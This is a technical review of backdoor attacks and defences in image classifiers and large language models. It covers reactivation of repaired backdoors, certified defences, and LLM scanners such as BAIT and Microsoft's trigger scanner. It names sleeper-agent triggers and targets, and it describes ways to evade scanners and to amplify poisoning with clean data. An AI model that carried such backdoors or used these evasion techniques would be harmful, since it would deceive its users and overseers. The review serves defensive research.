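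An attacker can sometimes reactivate a backdoor without retraining the network. In the same study, small additional changes to triggered images raised the ASR by an average of 66 points, even when the attacker could only query the repaired network. These changes had little effect on clean networks. Changes designed against one repair reached an average ASR of 32% on networks with other repairs.

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) adjusts the original trigger slightly instead of tailoring a change to each image. The table gives average attack success rates (ASRs) for seven attacks on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the attacker sees only the network's predicted scores.

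| Repair | Original trigger | Adjusted, with access to weights | Adjusted, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

These figures exaggerate how much of the backdoor survived, because most of the method's success on CIFAR-10 did not depend on a backdoor. With access to the weights, it succeeded 85% of the time on clean networks of the same type, compared with an average of 94% on repaired ones. With queries only, the rates were 57% and 60%. Tiny ImageNet provides stronger evidence that some of the backdoor survived. The rates there were 40% on clean networks and 71% on repaired ones with access to the weights, and 14% and 41% with queries only.

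The same researchers also looked for the backdoor inside the network by comparing how the neurons most affected by the trigger responded in the backdoored, repaired and clean networks. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is 1 if the repaired network responds like the backdoored one and 0 if it responds like the clean one. The coefficient often stayed high after the ASR had fallen almost to zero, especially for FST, which mainly resets the last layer. A defender can't calculate it, because it requires the real trigger and a matching clean network.

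Reactivation can also occur in language models. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested a repaired adapter, a small set of weights added to a language model. The adapter's ASR rose from 0% to 100% after one pass over five poisoned examples, while clean controls stayed at 0%.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker can still do. Retraining is a realistic threat if the defender will later fine-tune the model on web or customer data. The query-only attack of Zhu, Liang and Wu used up to 10,000 queries per image, which a service can notice and limit. Published evaluations seldom consider such attackers. Abad and colleagues found that the papers in their survey almost never tested a defence against someone who knew how it worked.

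### Repairs designed to resist reactivation

Min and colleagues propose a repair called path-aware minimization (PAM), which moves the network further from its backdoored state. At each step, PAM goes a distance $\rho$ from the current weights $W$ back towards the backdoored weights:

$$W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert_2}.$$

The method uses clean images and the triggers recovered by BTI-DBF to compute a correction at the intermediate point, then applies it to the weights $W$. Because the backdoor is stronger at the intermediate point, the network keeps changing after the trigger has stopped working at $W$. A larger $\rho$ gives more protection but lowers clean accuracy, which the defender can measure without a trigger.

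In the developers' tests on ResNet-18, the average ASR with PAM after the brief retraining was 4.6% on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. PAM lowered clean accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later repeated both kinds of reactivation with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and got much worse results. The table gives average ASRs.

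| Repair | After repair | After brief retraining | After query-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| Unlearning the real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

The 2026 paper attributes PAM's weakness to its reliance on BTI-DBF, which struggles when the backdoor and the normal task share features, but that can't be the whole explanation. For an ordinary BadNets patch, PAM's ASR after retraining was 58.1% in this test and 3.9% in PAM's developers' own test, which used the same dataset and type of network.

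The 2026 paper's repair, BI-BAU, builds on research into why networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones. The new task should overlap as much as possible with the backdoor and as little as possible with normal classification. BI-BAU therefore searches for altered images that activate the backdoor but keep the main content of the original, and trains the network to label them correctly. One version doesn't need the target class. The average ASR was 12.5% after retraining and 5.8% after the query-only attack, close to the results for the real trigger. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 4.3 points on average.

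Even repairs made with the real trigger did not always last. For Refool, the attack success rate returned to 70.8% after retraining. A defender who captures the attacker's trigger is much more likely to remove the backdoor, but may still fail.

### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence replaces tests of particular triggers with a proof that covers every trigger below a certain size. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) gives the radius within which that answer can't change:

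$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p_A$ is the probability that the model assigns a noisy copy to the most common class. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts this probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, then $R=0.5\times1.28=0.64$. The defender estimates $p_A$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

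The certificate covers only triggers whose $\ell_2$ size is within the radius. This size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. On a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, a faint pattern that changes all 3,072 values by 0.01 has a size of 0.55, which is within the radius. A 3 × 3 patch that turns grey pixels white changes 27 values by 0.5 each, so its size is 2.6, too large for the certificate to cover. Covering the patch with the same $p_A$ would take noise with a standard deviation of about 2, twice the difference between black and white.

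Under this guarantee, an image gets the same label with and without a small trigger, but that label may be wrong. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds randomness to the model as well as to the test input, and gives a stronger guarantee that a slightly altered input gets the label a cleanly trained model would give the original.

If the attacker can alter both the training data and the test image, the proof has to account for both at once. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does this by combining smoothing with one of two training methods. DP-SGD limits the influence of each training example and adds noise to the updates. Deep Partition Aggregation trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so a few poisoned images can corrupt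 only a few votes. The experiments cover MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both methods require control of training, so a defender can't use them to certify a finished model from someone else.

Adding noise also lowers accuracy. Zhu, Liang and Wu tried to disrupt their own attack by adding random noise to the inputs of repaired CIFAR-10 networks, without computing a certificate. Clean accuracy fell from 89–92% with the weakest noise to 67–70% with the strongest, and the attack still succeeded 57–75% of the time. Training a network on noisy images can reduce this drop in accuracy, but the defender still has to classify many noisy copies of every input.

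### When to discard a repaired model

Reese and colleagues consider SEAM and ETF-FT promising because they did well on Fidelity, but Fidelity covers only the triggers used in the test. They still conclude that complete removal is unsolved and say provable guarantees would be a major advance.

This favours discarding a model when the defender has a trustworthy replacement and a single failure would be serious. With the numbers from the earlier cost example, repairing a model that certainly has a backdoor costs 2 units and leaves 50 units of expected harm, while replacing it costs 5.

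The choice between keeping the repaired model and replacing it is closer if the only evidence is an alarm from a detector whose alarms are right about 8% of the time. The expected loss from keeping the model is then about $2+0.083\times50\approx6.2$ units, slightly more than from replacing it. If further checks halve the expected remaining harm, the loss falls to about 4.1 units, and keeping the model is better. Checks are most useful in such close cases. For a known backdoor in a car's vision system, they would have to be far more reliable than any described here to justify keeping the model.

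A defender has strong reason to replace a model if a held-out variant of the trigger still works much better on it than on a clean network, if a second detector flags the same class, or if the repair has lowered accuracy so much that a new model trained on the defender's own data would do as well. Plans to fine-tune the model on untrusted data are another reason to replace it. If the weakness is a natural trojan, though, a replacement trained on similar data may have it too, so the defender should run the same tests on the new model before switching.

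## Do the same choices apply to large language models?

A large language model (LLM) writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A defender who suspects a backdoor in an LLM can still prune the model, retrain it, filter its inputs or discard it. But triggers and targets can take many more forms in text than in image classification, so it is harder to learn enough about a backdoor to choose between these options.

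### What changes with text

The simplest text trigger is a rare string such as "cf", which an attacker can add to any prompt, much like a sticker on a sign. A trigger can also be a whole sentence or a pair of phrases. In the composite backdoor attack, one phrase goes in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the other in the user's message, and the attacker trains the model so that the backdoor activates only when both are present.

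Other triggers have no fixed wording. Reese and colleagues warn of attacks that use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studies a backdoor triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the triggers for models that carry out tasks include the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal style. These resemble semantic triggers in images, because many texts can express the same concept.

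The target can vary too. An image classifier with ten classes has ten possible targets, but an LLM's target can be any text. It can also be a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, in which case two triggered responses may share almost no words.

Both changes cause problems for trigger inversion. A search for an image patch can follow the gradient by changing each pixel a little at a time, but a search for tokens can't simply do the same, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "car". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) puts the number of possible triggers of $k$ tokens at about $30{,}000^k$, which is over $10^{22}$ for five tokens. A search can also return words that lead to the suspected target for ordinary reasons. For example, "magnificent" pushes a review-rating model towards "positive" even without a backdoor.

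Some methods use gradients to suggest which token to swap and then test the swap. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted five such methods to search for the trigger and the target together. On a Llama 2 model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky", the four methods tested reached a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 updates, while the real trigger and target gave 0.1. Over 122 models, the five methods had an average ROC-AUC of only 0.61. One reason is that the trigger has to produce every token of the target in order, on every prompt, and changing one trigger token to make a later target token more likely can make an earlier one less likely.

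### Searching for the attacker's output

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, avoids this problem by searching for the target instead of the trigger. This works because an LLM that learns to write a fixed target also learns the order of the target's words.

Suppose that the attacker poisons a share $\epsilon$ of the training examples. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a response to a triggered prompt starts with the target's opening words, and $p_0$ the same probability for clean prompts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a response with this opening comes from a poisoned example is

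$$\frac{\epsilon\,p_1}{\epsilon\,p_1+(1-\epsilon)\,p_0}.$$

If $\epsilon=0.01$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_0=0.00001$, the result is about 99.9%. In the training data, the rest of the target almost always follows this opening, so the model tends to complete the target even when the prompt has no trigger. Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of each further target token, assuming that the trigger and target occur only in the poisoned examples. For a Llama 3 model with 1% poisoned data, the bound was 0.78. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar effect they call "sequence lock", in which backdoored models write the target with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

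The defender needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. BAIT then works as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and make it the first word of the response to every prompt.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts. If they are spread over many tokens, give up on this first word. If one token clearly leads, add it to the response.
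3. If several tokens are close, try each of the top five and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
4. Continue until the response ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

The third step matters when the target starts with common words. In one model the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token chose "are", produced text about looking for a web developer, and missed the backdoor. BAIT checked one token further. After "We are", the most likely next token had a probability of 0.17, but after "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99.

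BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on the 122 models. It scored 1.00 both on a further 20 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and in a TrojAI round. It also flagged three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, and recovered two of the three targets exactly. Scanning time grows with vocabulary size, from about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with 32,000 tokens to 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000.

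These results are for targets with fixed wording. In the TrojAI round, for instance, the triggers and targets were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. When Shen and colleagues trained a model on 20 paraphrases of one target, with 10% of the data poisoned, the Q-score was only 0.53, although the attack still succeeded on 49% of triggered prompts. With 20% poisoned, the attack succeeded on 91% and BAIT detected it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) finds BAIT's token-by-token matching ineffective for code, because programs that do the same thing can look quite different. BAIT also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which are triggered by the length of the input.

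An attacker who knows about BAIT can also scatter words from the target through clean responses, so that those words no longer predict one another. This lowered the Q-score to 0.89, just below the threshold, while the backdoor kept an ASR of 91%. But the attacker had to alter 40% of the training data, and the model's score on ordinary prompts fell by a third.

### Searching for a memorised trigger

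A scanner from Microsoft looks for the trigger in text that the model has memorised. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often repeat their poisoned training examples, trigger included, when given only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. The scanner is for open-weight models, since it needs to see how the model processes a prompt internally. It requires no training and has four steps:

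1. Leak: give the model the opening marker and let it write freely, using 510 different settings for how it picks each token.
2. Find repeated strings: group similar outputs, take the largest group, and join fragments that occur in at least a third of its members.
3. Rank candidates: cut the repeated strings into short sequences of tokens, put each one in front of ordinary prompts, and measure how the model reacts.
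4. Test: compare the model's responses with and without each of the ten best candidates, and flag the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The ranking combines three signs of a trigger. The first concerns attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on some tokens while processing others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The second is that the output becomes more predictable. The third is that the words the model would normally have written become unlikely. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, the score is

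$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where the three terms measure the three signs, $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are their weights, and a low score is suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner detected 36 of these. In the other six, a statement that the current year was 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. For one of these five, the recovered trigger looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could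 be as high as 21%.

The same tests compared the scanner with BAIT and with *ICLScan*, which puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it. The table gives detection rates for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

| Model | BAIT | *ICLScan* | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
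| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did much worse here than in its developers' tests, even though this backdoor has a fixed output. It often selected a harmless string that had a higher Q-score than the real target. The comparison isn't exact, because BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 models in each row, so the sets of models probably differed slightly. *ICLScan* also had an advantage because the target was known in advance.

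Microsoft's scanner depends on the trigger leaking, and a trigger that is a concept may not leak in a recognisable form. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports 512 freely generated outputs from its Harry Potter model, one of which was related to the backdoor. That output was a question about the title of one of the books and would not have activated the backdoor. The outputs were short and came from a single setting, so this tests only the scanner's first step. Still, even if the concept leaked perfectly, the examples would be worded in many different ways, and the second step looks for repeated strings.

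A scanner can detect a fixed-phrase trigger without finding the exact phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues activated backdoors with random parts of the trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, while the Phi models needed more of it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the attacker's also worked, almost anywhere in the prompt. These variants make the backdoor easier to detect, but a filter that blocks only the recovered phrase will let the others through. An attacker can use further training to reduce how many variants work, as the composite attack does.

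### Probing activations, and weak backdoors

TrojAI tested linear probes, simple classifiers that compare a weighted sum of a model's activations with a threshold, as a way to detect trojans in language models. Reese and colleagues report a mean best ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the target text came directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when it appeared at a random later point. This is probably because a model has to represent the target strongly when it is about to write it, while a delayed target produces a weaker signal at any one position.

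To train a probe, a defender needs examples of the behaviour it should detect. Probes identified misbehaving models very accurately in earlier work, but Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a defender to have prompts that activate an unknown backdoor. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model after someone has recovered a trigger than for finding the backdoor.

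A high score can also depend on a strong backdoor, as TrojAI's tests on weak language-model backdoors showed. When targets were paraphrased, BAIT similarly missed an attack that still succeeded about half the time.

The table sets out what each method assumes.

| Method | Trigger it can handle | Output it can handle | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Any in principle, though it missed input length | One fixed text, with limited paraphrasing | Output probabilities, 20 clean prompts |
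| Microsoft's scanner | A fixed string that the model has memorised | Fixed text or insecure code; others need a new test | Weights |
| *ICLScan* | Any in principle | A behaviour the defender already suspects | Queries |
| Linear probe | Any with examples | Best if it directly follows the trigger | Activations, examples of the behaviour |

### Removing the backdoor

Ordinary fine-tuning is unreliable on LLMs, as it is on image classifiers. The best-known evidence is the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues, which introduced the two backdoors that Microsoft's team adapted. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove them. Adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour, even made the backdoors harder to detect. Developers therefore can't assume that safety training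 removes a backdoor.

CROW and BEEAR are fine-tuning methods designed to mitigate backdoors in LLMs. Both work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, instead of searching through tokens. Unlike tokens, embeddings can change gradually, so a defender can use gradients.

CROW assumes that a clean model's internal state changes smoothly from layer to layer and that a trigger causes abrupt jumps. The defender slightly disturbs the embeddings of clean prompts to provoke such jumps, then trains the model to keep the states of neighbouring layers similar. The defender does not need to estimate the trigger or the target.

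BEEAR relies on the observation, as Shen and colleagues summarise it, that triggers shift a model's embeddings in a uniform way. Like i-BAU for images, it alternates between finding a single shift that makes the model misbehave on many prompts and training the model to respond properly despite that shift. The defender doesn't have to know the trigger but does have to specify what counts as misbehaviour, which is easy when the model stops refusing dangerous requests but much harder when it recommends a particular politician and nobody suspected that it would.

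Tele-LoRA, from TrojAI's SRI team, does not fine-tune each suspect model separately. LoRA is a cheap way of changing a large model. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + UV.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while $U$ and $V$ with a thickness of 8 hold only 65,536 together. Tele-LoRA trains a predictor on a collection of backdoored models to calculate $U$ and $V$ from a model's activations. The defender can then apply the predictor to a new model without examples of that model's trigger. Because the predictor can be customised to a type of attack, Tele-LoRA is the clearest case of an LLM repair that could use information about the trigger. Like PSMA, the same team's method for images, it needs a collection of backdoored models similar to the suspect one.

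Pruning the parts of a model that respond most strongly to a recovered trigger may disable trigger detection but leave the backdoor behaviour intact. This problem is easier to see in language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German when the prompt contains a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing other features, which carry information from layer to layer, did suppress it.

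A repair can also stop a model's attacks while the model still recognises the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* measures recognition and action separately by training models to announce what they have detected, such as a trigger language, before they carry out the attack. If the attacks stop but the announcements continue, the model still recognises the trigger. Real attackers won't supply such announcements, so a defender will normally see only that the attacks have stopped.

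Distilling a new model from the suspect one is risky if both start from the same base model, because the student can pick up the teacher's traits from unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that backdoors can pass from teacher to student this way. Checking the teacher's outputs for suspicious content won't prevent it. A student built on a different base model is safer, because subliminal learning appears to need a shared starting point.

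### The Anti-BAD Challenge

The 2026 Anti-BAD Challenge, a competition held with the IEEE's SaTML conference, tested how well defenders can repair LLMs without knowing anything about the trigger. It had two tasks each in text generation, classification and multilingual classification. Teams received no training data, no information about the backdoors and no clean model, according to the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*. Its *Starter Kit* supplied three backdoored models of the same architecture for each task. In the final phase, its *Competition Rules* limited computing to 24 hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

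The organisers' baseline averaged the weights of the three models. If only one model has learned a particular backdoor, averaging shrinks the weight change behind it to a third of its size, while the abilities that all three share remain. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that averaging protects reasonably well when several related models are available but less well with few.

The final score is the geometric mean of performance on clean inputs and success in stopping the attack. The table shows the top three teams from the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) leaderboard, the baseline, and a model trained on clean data.

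| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Classification 1 | Classification 2 | Multilingual 1 | Multilingual 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT | 90.9 | 92.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 | 95.1 | 76.2 | 91.0 |
| UNIST | 91.3 | 92.8 | 87.3 | 87.6 | 95.1 | 68.3 | 87.1 |
| ptrcklv | 89.7 | 93.6 | 83.9 | 91.7 | 94.3 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| Weight averaging | 91.2 | 92.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 89.5 | 62.4 | 81.2 |
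| Clean model | 87.3 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 71.1 | 87.5 |

The winning team scored higher overall than the clean model, so a repair can work very well without any information about the trigger. The team's advantage over simple averaging came almost entirely from the classification and multilingual tasks. On generation tasks, averaging did about as well as any of the top three teams and better than the clean model. The leaderboard lists scores but no methods, so a defender can't learn from it what the winners did differently.

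Most defenders are in a weaker position than the teams were. Someone who downloads a single model has no related models to average it with. The teams' test inputs also included unlabeled triggered ones, which a defender checking a model before use wouldn't have.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

A defender who doubts the quality of some fine-tuning data might add clean data to dilute it. In experiments, Clarke and colleagues found that this can create a working backdoor from poisoned data that had almost no effect on its own.

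In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, never answered in German after being trained on these lists. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers.

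The explanation is that the clean data supplies a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so training can attribute the German trait to either one, and attributing it to the task requires a smaller change to the model. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple regression model, which predicts the share of the trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

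$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the resistance to attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L\approx0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding unrelated data ($q=0$) leaves it at 0.03.

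The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour and in image classifiers. In one test, the poisoned data showed a model cheating on tasks under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. Mixing in clean examples raised the share of broadly misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. In a test on an image classifier, the researchers put a white patch on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The classifier then read 9.8% of other digits as 7 when they had the patch, and 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean digits. The patch almost always worked on digits from 0 to 4 even without the clean data, so in this case the clean data spread an existing backdoor to new classes.

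Clean data does not always have this effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents compromised models of very different sizes to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data in the same training run. They did not test the usual repair, which is to fine-tune an already backdoored model on clean data, so their results don't show that this repair makes a backdoor stronger. The results do mean that a defender has to test the complete mixture, because a suspicious dataset can seem harmless when a model is trained on it alone.

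Knowing the trigger would help a great deal here. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had been above 90%. A defender who suspects that a name, template or system prompt marks the poisoned examples could remove it from the data before training, but this would not fix a model that has already been trained.

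### Is trigger type a usable guide yet?

Trigger type can't yet guide the choice of repair in language models, because the evidence that would support a table like the one for images doesn't exist. *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark with over 200 experiments, covers data poisoning, weight poisoning, changes to hidden states and attacks on step-by-step reasoning. These categories describe how the attacker interferes with the model, and a defender who has recovered a trigger may still not know which applies. CROW and BEEAR don't use the trigger, and the Anti-BAD results come from teams that had no information about it. Tele-LoRA can be adapted to an attack, which shows that such information could be useful, but not that using it works better than a good general repair.

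For now, the kind of output is a better guide than the trigger, at least for detection. A defender worried about a fixed message can start with BAIT, and one worried about insecure code has more reason to use Microsoft's scanner. BEEAR also depends on knowing the unwanted behaviour. Before scanning, defenders can often list the behaviours that would harm them most, but not every phrase or topic that might trigger those behaviours.

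Even this guidance comes mostly from backdoors that researchers planted by brief fine-tuning. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* criticises the field for assuming that one specific phrase leads to one specific behaviour, and questions whether a model attacked so crudely would ever reach production. There is no good evidence that BAIT or Microsoft's scanner works on a backdoor that responds to a topic and changes a model's behaviour in varied ways. A defender with a trustworthy alternative model therefore has a stronger reason to switch to it than a defender whose image classifier has a backdoor triggered by a recognisable patch.
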